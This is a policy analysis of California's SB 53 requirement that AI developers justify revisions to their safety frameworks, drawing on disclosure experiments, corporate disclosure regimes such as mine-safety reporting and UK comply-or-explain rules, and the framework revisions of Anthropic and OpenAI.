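Each participant played one of two roles. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in several jars after a brief look from a distance. Advisers examined the jars more closely and sent the estimators suggestions. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the estimator guessed accurately. They paid the other advisers more when the estimator guessed high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the conflict.

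Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 per jar on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. The average estimates in the three conditions were about $14, $17 and $18, so estimators guessed higher when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden.

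Cain and colleagues give two explanations. Advisers may feel that they have done their moral duty by disclosing the conflict and are now free to exaggerate, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate deliberately because they expect the estimator to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examined both explanations and also found that people discount biased advice better when they see it next to unbiased advice. For safety frameworks, this suggests publishing an outside evaluator's opinion of a change beside the developer's justification, though SB 53 doesn't require the outside opinion.

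The coin-jar experiment is better evidence about how honest justifications will be than about how often developers will loosen their frameworks. The advisers could not get rid of their conflict of interest, so disclosure could affect only how they behaved once they had it. A developer can avoid publishing a justification by keeping its commitment. If it does publish one, it may overstate its case because it expects sceptical readers, or feel that it has been open enough because it followed the legal procedure.

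Other laboratory results are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that the results conflict, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. Deliberate deception will seldom be so clear to readers of a safety framework, because a company may sincerely believe that a test that delays its products is also a poor test.

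In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still worsen the problem of dishonest advice, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second finding applies to AI only if customers choose developers partly for their safety practices, as clients in the experiment could choose advisers for their accuracy.

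### How much a good reason reduces the penalty

Political scientists have measured how the audience reacts. Most of these studies use the design of Tomz's 2007 survey experiments. He told a sample of Americans that one country had invaded another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops and then did not. The outcome was the same in both, so any difference in approval measures the penalty for the empty threat. According to a later paper by Levy and colleagues, the penalty was 16 percentage points, and 72 percent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Tomz found the penalty throughout the population, but especially among politically active citizens. If AI is similar, the small group that follows safety policy closely may react more strongly than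 the general public.

A 16-point penalty for backing down may not change anyone's behaviour. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared this penalty with the political damage of going to war. A president who expects to lose 16 points by backing down and 20 by fighting would still back down. Halden likewise has to weigh the penalty for dropping its test against what it gains by doing so.

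Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) extended the experiment by telling some respondents that the president had backed down because of new information. Approval of this president was 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for one who had never made a threat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, repeated this test with 2,226 people recruited online in the summer of 2014. They also added the opposite broken promise, in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In the versions with new information, respondents read that the president had learned something relevant to American interests and that military experts agreed with the new course. Between 365 and 378 people read each version.

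| What the president did | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force, then did nothing | 29% |
| Threatened force, then did nothing after new information | 65% |
| Threatened force, and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force after new information | 51% |

Backing down from a threat without a reason reduced the president's approval by 22 points. When the reason was new information, approval was 14 points higher than for a president who had never made the threat. Breaking a promise to stay out reduced approval by 12 points without a reason. With a reason, the drop was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

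New information removed more than 80 percent of the penalty for joining the war and more than offset the penalty for backing down. If a developer's justification worked this well, the duty to justify could easily backfire. In the previous section's model, the duty made loosening less damaging for Halden once an explanation removed more than about 37 percent of the loss.

A real justification would probably have a smaller effect. Respondents were told as a fact that the president had received new information, so they had no reason to wonder whether he had made it up. A developer can only assert its reason, and its critics will dispute it. Respondents were also told that experts supported the new decision, which would change many people's opinion of the decision itself. Levy and colleagues separated the two elements in a follow-up survey and found that each reduced the penalty, new information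 slightly more than expert agreement. The experiment therefore shows that people forgive a change of course when they have reason to think it wise, as a legislature would want them to. It is much weaker evidence that they forgive any change that comes with a stated reason.

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) also found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that giving a justification reduces the penalty a president faces for backing down, even among political opponents. The people most likely to study an AI company's revised framework often already distrust the company. If a president's opponents can accept a justification, safety advocates may sometimes accept one too.

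### Which broken promises people punish

Levy and colleagues did not expect the two kinds of broken promise to carry different penalties, and they can only suggest explanations. One is that the threat was specific. The president had said that the United States would send forces if the attack continued, so respondents could easily see that he had broken his word. The promise to stay out had no conditions, and respondents may have taken it to mean "for now". Respondents who received no explanation from the president were also 8 percentage points more likely to assume that he had new information when he joined the war than when he backed down, which suggests that some people supply an excuse when a leader doesn't.

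If the first explanation is right, a developer that promises a six-week trial before every release will face more disapproval for dropping it than one that promises "appropriate testing". That would give developers another reason to write vague frameworks. This is a guess, because Levy and colleagues did not test the wording of the promise.

Part of their result has also failed to replicate. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again penalized a president who backed down from a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out of a war than of one who behaved consistently. The penalty for empty threats, which several teams have found, is better supported than a general dislike of inconsistency.

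People also care about how keeping a promise would affect them. Clark, in *Trade Rage*, studied threats to raise tariffs and found that Americans penalised the president for making the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because consumers were wary of paying for the tariffs. Similarly, customers waiting for a better AI model might be pleased if a developer dropped a promised safety test that was delaying it, while people who don't use the product but would bear the risk might object.

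A published reason might help people other than the one who wrote it. *Justifying Dissent*, a paper on why people voice unpopular opinions, gives the example of a credible study suggesting that defunding the police would increase violent crime. Someone who already opposed defunding may become more willing to say so in public, because they can now attribute their view to the evidence rather than to racial intolerance. This makes it harder for the audience to tell whether the speaker is intolerant. In the previous section's example, Halden's justification gave its rival the same kind of cover.

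### Reasons with nothing in them

A developer might publish a justification with almost no content. In the best-known experiment on such reasons, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and ask to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush, or an empty one, that the experimenter had to make copies.

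When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed without a reason, 93 percent with the empty reason and 94 percent with the real one. When the experimenter had 20 pages, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 percent. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one for the small favour but had no effect for the larger one. The groups were small, with only 15 or 16 people in each five-page condition, so the exact percentages mean little.

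Langer and colleagues explained the result by arguing that people pay little attention when little is at stake, so they respond to the form of a reason without considering its content. If readers of safety frameworks behave the same way, a sentence of boilerplate could satisfy them about a minor revision but not about the abolition of a whole category of tests. A developer could exploit this by loosening its framework in many small steps, each with a bland explanation. But people who read safety frameworks usually do so slowly and on purpose, while the people at the photocopier had only a second or two to answer a stranger.

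### From students and voters to AI companies

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published survey experiment on how people react when an AI company breaks or revises a safety promise. One would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe a company that drops a safety test and vary the explanation it gives: none, a vague reason, a specific reason, or an admission that the test was slowing it down. They could then ask respondents whether they would still buy from the company, work for it or want stricter laws. One version should include a critic who disputes the reason, since the experiments on presidents left this out. Respondents who buy AI systems for businesses would be more informative than a general sample, because one large customer can matter more to a developer than thousands of individual users.

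Because researchers tell respondents about the broken promise, even a good survey of this kind can estimate how much a reason softens the reaction of people who know about a change, but not how many people will know about it.

The participants differ from AI companies in more basic ways. Students estimating coins can gain or lose a few dollars, and respondents who disapprove of an imaginary president lose nothing. A developer deciding whether to drop a test may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, which could outweigh any effect of accountability on how carefully its executives think. It also decides as a group. Colleagues can catch one another's mistakes, but they can also talk one another into a shared excuse, and each member of a committee may feel little responsibility for its decision.

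Unlike these participants, companies also usually have lawyers and communications staff review a justification before anyone outside sees it. These reviewers are good at finding wording that is both defensible and reassuring, but they may also warn executives before the vote that a proposed reason would not survive scrutiny. An experiment on individuals who write down their own thoughts can't show which the reviewers would do more often.

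## Studies of companies that must disclose or explain departures

Companies in other industries have had to disclose or explain broken commitments for decades, and researchers have measured how they behaved with their own money at stake. None of the duties studied is identical to SB 53's. UK companies must explain departures from a code written by others, US companies must disclose changes to their own ethics code, and US mine owners must publish safety records without giving reasons. Companies often evaded their duties in some cases, but injuries in the mines fell.

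### Climate targets that companies could drop in silence

Companies that don't have to explain changes to their climate targets may simply stop mentioning the old ones. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020 but did not mention it in its financial statements when that year came. The airline had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

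*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had reported an emissions target ending in 2020 to CDP, which runs the largest survey of corporate climate disclosures. Of these companies, 633 met their targets and 88 reported that they had missed them. The other 320, or 31 percent, stopped reporting on the target before the final year without having reached it. Some of this last group had moved to a more ambitious goal. But 63 percent of the companies in the group that had a target for total emissions would have missed it, judging by the emissions they disclosed.

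The researchers then compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, looking for a penalty in share prices, trading volume, media sentiment, environmental ratings and shareholder proposals. They found almost none. The exception was a lower score from one rating agency, MSCI, for companies that had missed unambitious targets. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies first announced their targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target and face little penalty for missing it.

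One likely reason is that hardly anyone knew. Journalists covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. In the earlier model of Halden's decision, a duty to explain helps most when few people would otherwise notice. If the chance that people notice is only about 3 percent, almost any duty that draws their attention should help.

Journalists covered the failures of three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports, but only a third of the failed companies with such reports did so. In the days around the articles, FedEx shares did about 4 percent worse than expected and Kraft Heinz shares about 6 percent worse. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are too few to rule out coincidence, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish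 candid companies more than those that hide their failures. A duty to disclose that applies to all companies should reduce this unfairness, provided that they all obey it.

Another of their results gives less support to such a duty. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34 percent of companies let their targets disappear, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer to let a target disappear rather than report a failure. Another possibility is that companies in the other countries exaggerate their successes. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether mandatory disclosure caused the difference.

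The study has other limits. The companies reported their own progress, and with only 88 failures, the study could have missed a modest penalty. Companies could also blame the pandemic for failures in 2020, though the results held when the researchers left out the industries it hit hardest.

By contrast, Ernst found that the European Union's Non-Financial Reporting Directive improved companies' environmental performance overall. The EU adopted the directive in 2014 to make large companies publish environmental and social information. Ernst compared EU companies with companies elsewhere, before and after the directive, and found no effect in energy, materials and utilities, the sectors that pollute most. If the same holds for AI, a disclosure duty would protect safety commitments that are easy to keep better than those that are hard to keep, which developers have most reason to drop.

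### Comply or explain in the United Kingdom

A comply-or-explain rule lets a company depart from a standard if it publicly says why. The UK applies this kind of rule to corporate governance. For example, the Combined Code, in force from the end of 1998 to October 2004, allowed a listed company to have one person serve as both chair and chief executive if it gave a reason in its annual report.

*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 large non-financial companies over this period and found that compliance rose, but that companies often gave standard explanations when they did not comply. The working version (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) checked eight provisions in nearly 1,300 annual reports. Average compliance with a provision rose from 77 to 91 percent. The largest rise, from 35 to 80 percent, was for a provision that limited directors'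 notice periods to a year.

It is unclear how much of this the Code caused. The Code applied to every company in the sample, so there was no comparison group, and the collapse of the American companies Enron and WorldCom made investors everywhere more attentive to governance.

The explanations were poor. The researchers called an explanation specific if it gave verifiable facts about the company's circumstances, and general otherwise. BBA gave a specific explanation when it wrote that three new directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle before choosing a senior independent director. Reuters gave a general one when it said it considered such an appointment "to be unnecessary at present". The researchers did not ask whether a reason made business sense, so their standard was lenient. Even so, companies gave a specific explanation for only about two in ten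 departures, a general one for about six, and none for the other two.

Companies that stopped complying with a provision are the closest equivalent to an AI developer loosening its framework. Most of them gave no explanation. In the whole sample, only one gave a specific, verifiable reason that went beyond a temporary problem such as a chief executive's resignation. AI developers will probably omit the reason less often, because California can fine them for omitting it, whereas the Combined Code left enforcement to shareholders. But a fine for giving no reason does not prevent developers from giving a general one like the one from Reuters.

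Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also tested whether investors cared about the quality of explanations. They compared two hypothetical portfolios, one of companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations, and one of companies that departed from the Code with a general explanation or none. The first earned about 5 percent a year more than the second. The gap exceeded 12 percent after the researchers adjusted for company size and book-to-market ratio. If many investors had been reading the explanations, they would have bought shares in the first group and sold shares in the second until prices reflected the difference. The researchers concluded that shareholders paid little attention to what companies wrote.

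That conclusion is plausible, but governance alone is unlikely to account for a gap of 12 percent a year. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. The companies that gave poor explanations may also have been weaker for unrelated reasons.

The supermarket chain Morrison had no non-executive directors, departed from six of the eight provisions, and explained the departures badly or not at all. Shareholders apparently raised no objection while the business did well. In July 2004, after a takeover, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and more followed. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and several more by September. Pressure that comes only after something has gone wrong may be good enough for a supermarket, but it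 is much less useful against the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

More recent figures suggest that investors can deter departures without reading the explanations. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the UK code, reviews the annual reports of 100 companies each year. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that the number disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. ISS's *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) attributes the 2024 drop mainly to companies aligning executives' pension contributions with those of other staff. Anyone can check whether a company has done this by comparing two percentages.

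The regulator does not regard the decline in departures as a success. In its March guidance, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to view departures with suspicion. Companies therefore declared full compliance even when another arrangement would have served their shareholders better. A former fund manager, writing for the Institute of Directors (IoD), argued that a company that departs from any provision risks the wrath of shareholders and the media, "so why bother?" The number of companies with a departure has since risen to 39 out of 100, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The rise may reflect the regulator's encouragement, but the companies were also reporting against a new code for the first time.

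A duty to explain can therefore deter departures if the audience dislikes every departure, whatever the company says about it. If outsiders were as suspicious of changes by AI developers, this would discourage developers from loosening their frameworks, but also from replacing a bad test with a better one. Outsiders may be harder to alarm in this case, though. UK investors know the national code and treat it as the normal way to run a company, whereas an AI developer departs only from its own earlier document, and few outsiders are sure the earlier version was right.

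### Waivers from a company's own code of ethics

An American rule on ethics codes is a closer parallel, because the company writes the code and can change it. Before Enron collapsed, its board had let executives take lucrative stakes in entities used to move the company's assets and debts off its books. Congress responded with section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers. The company must also promptly disclose any amendment to the code and any waiver that allows one of these officers to depart from it. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the company has five business days to do this and may publish the disclosure on its own website.

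Rodrigues and Stegemoller, in *Placebo Ethics*, examined 200 randomly chosen companies over five years and found one disclosed waiver of a code of ethics. They compared the companies' waiver disclosures with their disclosures under an overlapping rule and identified 33 cases in which a company appeared to have broken the law by not disclosing a waiver. In another 70 cases, no waiver was needed because the company had diluted its code so far that it no longer prohibited conflicts of interest like Enron's.

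Rodrigues and Stegemoller also collected every waiver that companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the six years after the act passed. They found only 36, and share prices generally did not react to them. They suggest that companies used the procedure for harmless matters and disclosed the awkward ones less openly, if at all.

The total of 36 is probably too low. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that waivers were rare but that companies generally posted them on their own websites instead of filing them with the SEC. A company has to keep such a notice online for only 12 months, so researchers who looked later could miss it. This may also explain some of the 33 apparent violations. Even then, the rule would have made it hard for investors to find what companies disclosed.

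The law professor Donald Langevoort agreed in *Placebo Statutes?* (2010) that the rule had failed, but he put less of the blame on companies and their lawyers. He recounts that the SEC defined a waiver as the approval of a "material departure" from the code. Many codes allowed a conflict of interest if independent directors reviewed it and found it fair. An American Bar Association committee told the SEC that such a decision was not a waiver and asked it to say so in the rule. The SEC did not say in the rule whether it was. Lawyers evidently learned the narrow reading of "waiver" from one another, and Langevoort knew of no prominent case in which the SEC had challenged it.

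Langevoort disputes Rodrigues and Stegemoller's assumption that a sound code should prohibit every conflict of interest involving senior executives. He thinks it needs to prohibit only conflicts that are hidden or unfair to the company. If he is right, some of the codes they counted as diluted were ordinary. But their main finding does not depend on this, since companies with such codes still had almost nothing to disclose.

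SB 53 leaves a similar gap because it does not define "material modification". Section 406 suggests that developers' lawyers will read the term narrowly, and that this reading will become normal unless an official objects early. It also suggests that some developers will write so much discretion into their frameworks that they seldom need to modify them.

Langevoort also thinks that insiders who want to hide misconduct will do so despite a disclosure duty, but that the duty is valuable because it creates a legal remedy against them when the truth comes out. A count of disclosures would miss this benefit. SB 53 could work the same way, since the Attorney General can sue over a missing or misleading justification. For section 406, however, the threat of legal action was weak because nobody seemed to be enforcing it.

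Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues studied a much larger sample in *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, covering all 2,121 filings about amendments and waivers from 2004 to 2020. They used software to sort the filings by topic and found that updates and clarifications had become the most common type, while the total number of filings had fallen. Filings about waivers or substantive changes were longer and harder to read, which may reflect evasion or only that important changes take more explaining. Share prices did not react significantly, but trading volume and volatility did, which suggests that some investors noticed the filings and disagreed about what they meant. Rodrigues and Stegemoller may therefore have been too quick to treat flat prices as a sign that the information was trivial.

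One study suggests that section 406 had some benefit. According to *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* (Venzuela, 2016), Ahluwalia, Ferrell and Ferrell found that companies had to correct their published earnings less often when their senior financial officers adopted a code of ethics. Well-run companies may be more likely to adopt a code, so the code may not be the cause. The finding also concerns having a code, whereas Rodrigues and Stegemoller studied the disclosure of exceptions to it, so both could be correct. Similarly, SB 53's requirement to have a framework and follow it could make AI safer even if the duty to justify changes deterred no one from loosening it.

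### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The strongest evidence that publicity can change conduct comes from American mines. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires mine operators that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) explains that these records cover specified violations, orders, citations, legal actions and deaths. A company must also file a separate Form 8-K when federal inspectors issue certain orders, including imminent danger orders, which signal a particularly serious breach.

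The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, already published this information on its website. The law only added a place where investors would see it. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) used this to measure the effect of the added publicity in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*. They compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not, before and after the law.

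Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where several of the researchers worked, reports that safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the mines the law covered, relative to other mines. Productivity fell by 0.9 percent, which makes the result more believable because real safety measures usually take time and labour, while manipulating records takes very little of either.

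Investors also reacted to information that was already public. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website, and the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse. In an earlier draft of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, the average fall in a company's value after such a filing was 0.39 percent. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

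The injury figures are weakened by the fact that mine operators report injuries themselves and do not report all of them. *Evaluation of the Completeness of Injury and Illness Reporting* compared federal records for Illinois mines with workers' compensation claims to find out why some cases were missing. Companies that had to show their records to investors had a new reason to leave injuries out. They had less control over citations, which federal inspectors issue. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, notes that the 11 percent fall was in citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections can't explain it. But the comparison can still mislead if something else affected SEC-registered mine owners differently from other owners after 2010.

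For SB 53, the mine study is good evidence that it matters where information appears, but it provides little evidence about justifications, because mine owners had to report the number of citations and not their reasons for incurring them. In Halden's terms, the mine law raised the chance that people would notice, but it didn't give the company a prescribed occasion to soften their reaction. SB 53 raises that chance and also gives the company such an occasion.

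### Four conditions for disclosure to change conduct

The mines differed from the other cases in four ways that probably mattered. The outcome could be counted, the audience could act on it, readers could compare companies on the same measures, and someone outside the company checked the facts.

| | Countable outcome | Audience able to act | Comparison across companies | Outside check | What companies did |
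|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Citations and injuries | Investors, who saw the record in filings | Same measures for all | Federal inspectors | Citations fell 11%, injuries 13% |
| UK governance code | Compliance, but not the quality of reasons | Shareholders, who noticed compliance more than reasons | Same provisions for all | Mostly left to shareholders | Complied more, explained poorly |
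| Emissions targets | Emissions | Investors and rating agencies, mostly unaware of failures | Each company set its own target | Mostly self-reported | 31% let the target disappear |
| Ethics-code waivers | No | Investors, who rarely saw a waiver | Each company wrote its own code | No visible enforcement | Rarely disclosed waivers |

Four cases can't show how much each condition contributes, and other differences may matter, such as the direct safety regulation that mines already faced. But emissions are as countable as injuries, and companies dropped their emissions targets without consequences, so a countable measure is evidently not enough to deter them. In the UK, outcomes varied with the conditions within a single system. Companies increasingly met the provisions, which readers could check and compare, but wrote poor explanations, which were harder to judge.

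The justification duty largely fails the condition that readers have an outcome to count. Mines injure people every year, so a reader can compare one year with the next. The disasters that SB 53 covers should be so rare that a developer could weaken its tests for years before anything happened. Readers can count only the precautions, such as the number of weeks that outside experts spend testing each model. Halden promised a six-week test by biologists, which readers could count, but SB 53 would also have let it promise something vaguer. A legislature could easily help by requiring a standard table that lists each commitment a revision removes, weakens or adds.

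The duty to justify revisions partly meets the condition that its audience be able to act. Many people watch the few large AI developers, so a published revision is less likely to go unnoticed than a missed emissions target. It is less certain that those people can penalize the developers. *The Power of Explaining Your No* (University of Hong Kong, 2024) describes research on nearly 800,000 explanations that large investors gave for voting against company directors. The research found that these explanations were surprisingly effective at changing how companies were run. This is an exception to the finding that written reasons achieve little, but here the audience wrote the reasons and also had votes. A safety researcher who critiques a developer's framework has no such vote.

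Customers, employees and investors have more power over a developer, but their interests may differ from the public's. Safety violations can cost a mine's shareholders money through fines and stoppages, but an AI developer's investors may profit when it drops a slow test, at least until something goes wrong. The mine study also suggests that developers should have to publish revisions where their audience already looks, such as a single state register. SB 53 lets them use their own websites, an approach that served investors badly under section 406.

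SB 53 makes companies fairly easy to compare. Every large developer must cover the same ten topics, so a reader can see if one company stops using outside evaluators while its competitors continue. Comparing how strict the companies are is harder, because each chooses its own thresholds and wording.

Companies and their lawyers can also pick up bad habits by comparing themselves with others. Lawyers, for example, copied one another's narrow reading of "waiver". Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set emissions targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance, possibly because they had seen that others missed their targets without being punished. If the first few AI developers to loosen their frameworks give vague reasons and face no consequences, other developers will be able to see that and may do the same.

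California's version of the duty is weakest on outside checks. Federal inspectors visit every American mine at least twice a year and write the citations that the company must then publish. An AI developer writes both its framework and its justification, and no California official routinely checks either. Illinois will require yearly audits, but they will cover only compliance with the law. The EU's AI Office is closer to a mine inspector because it can object to a framework's content. Congress had an easier task with Dodd-Frank than California's legislators did, because inspectors had already compiled an independent record and the law only had to put it in front of investors.

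## How developers revised their frameworks before and after January 2026

The mine study was convincing because researchers could follow the same mines before and after the law, and compare them with mines that the law didn't affect. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare the revisions that developers made before SB 53 took effect with those they have made since. Anthropic and OpenAI, which published the first frameworks in 2023, have the longest records. Both loosened some commitments before 2026 and usually explained why, although no law yet required it. Since the law took effect, OpenAI has published a separate framework to comply with it and promised to rewrite its older one, the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision that would test whether the justification duty deters loosening.

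*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the model-evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies with published frameworks. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon may have revised theirs quite differently, so a rate of loosening calculated from Anthropic and OpenAI would not describe the industry. Apart from Anthropic's 2026 revisions, which removed its pause commitment, the two companies' record is:

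| Date | Document | Loosened | Tightened | Was the loosening on the change list? | Reason given | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic's policy, 2.0 | Time between tests, from three months to six | Tracking of the company's own compliance | Yes | Rushed tests are worse tests | No |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic's policy, 2.1 | Nothing evident | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | – | – | No |
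| Apr 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2 | Persuasion dropped; rival-release clause added; fewer required tests | Safeguards reports; security controls | Mostly, but not the testing changes | Persuasion falls outside the framework's definition of severe harm; rivals may lack safeguards | No |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's policy, 2.2 | Protection against theft by insiders | Nothing evident | Yes | Summary calls the change minor | No |
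| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | New document | Manipulation covered, in exploratory form | No earlier version | Alignment with new laws | To later changes |
| Aug 2026 | Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | No new text yet | Monitoring and security, in practice | No new text yet | More capable models; a security breach | Probably not |

### Anthropic's revisions up to May 2025

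Anthropic's original policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months, and in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late. It extended the interval to six months in version 2.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists the missed deadline on its public page about the policy and explains that a longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality testing.

Anthropic's explanation for giving itself more time is specific and includes a fact that makes the company look bad, which is true of few of the UK companies' explanations in the previous section. A sceptic might still object that Anthropic needed three more days and gave itself three more months. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one domain were not designed to establish a safety margin mentioned in the old policy.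 It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It published all this fifteen months before SB 53 took effect.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, changed a footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, the set of protections against theft that Anthropic applies to models above certain capability thresholds. The only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by either group. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

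Anthropic disclosed this change, which it called "minor", published a marked-up comparison with the old text and added a changelog. Under SB 53, a developer could treat such a change as immaterial and give no reason, though the Attorney General might disagree because insiders are an obvious route for stealing a model.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it as limiting the deployment or development of models according to their risk levels. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was working on a new version with refined thresholds and safeguards. It published the new version on April 15.

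The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds. A model with High capability could significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability could open up a new route, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs sufficient safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

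Some of the changes made OpenAI's framework stricter or clearer. OpenAI introduced reports on whether its safeguards work and listed the security controls it would require for High models. It also began to track AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, as a separate category. The April announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the revision as a set of "targeted improvements". It also lists as improvements the removal of persuasion from the framework and a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival does less.

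#### Persuasion

Under the first version, OpenAI assessed whether a model could persuade or manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. Under the second, it addresses this risk through other measures, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning and investigations of misuse after release. OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which covers only events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

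Readers can examine and dispute this reason, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts did so at once. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack.

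This reason is less independent than it looks, though, because OpenAI introduced its five criteria for which risks to track in the same revision in which it used them to remove persuasion. A developer that can write its own criteria and then apply them will seldom lack a specific justification. OpenAI also used the criteria to move nuclear and radiological risks, along with some risks from autonomous models, into a new class of risks that it would research but not routinely test for. For nuclear weapons, it gave the further reason that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

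#### The rival-release clause

The most disputed addition concerns competitors. If another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of capability. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
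- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a pathogen, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50. Anyone seeking that help can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strict safeguards protect the public less than before, while OpenAI still pays for them and turns away legitimate biologists by mistake. It might reasonably loosen its safeguards so that they stop 95 of every 100 attempts.

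But the fourth condition would also allow 51. Only the second condition prevents this, and it relies on OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk. That estimate depends on whether attackers can switch to the rival's model in practice. If that model is expensive, slightly less capable or likely to be withdrawn in a month, OpenAI's safeguards still matter a great deal. OpenAI would be making this judgement just after a competitor had released a product with fewer restrictions.

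The fourth condition helps limit a race to the bottom. If two developers both adopted the clause, neither could make its safety commitments weaker than the other's, so they could not lead each other to loosen them. But a third developer without such a clause could still lead both to loosen theirs.

OpenAI's clause about rival developers allows weaker safeguards but doesn't waive them. Goldman and Kahn overstated it when they reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. But the clause is broader than OpenAI's announcement suggested, because it covers rivals that "develop or release" a high-risk system, while the announcement mentioned only a rival that "releases" one. A rival's unreleased model could therefore trigger the clause, although outsiders would find it much harder to check that model's safeguards.

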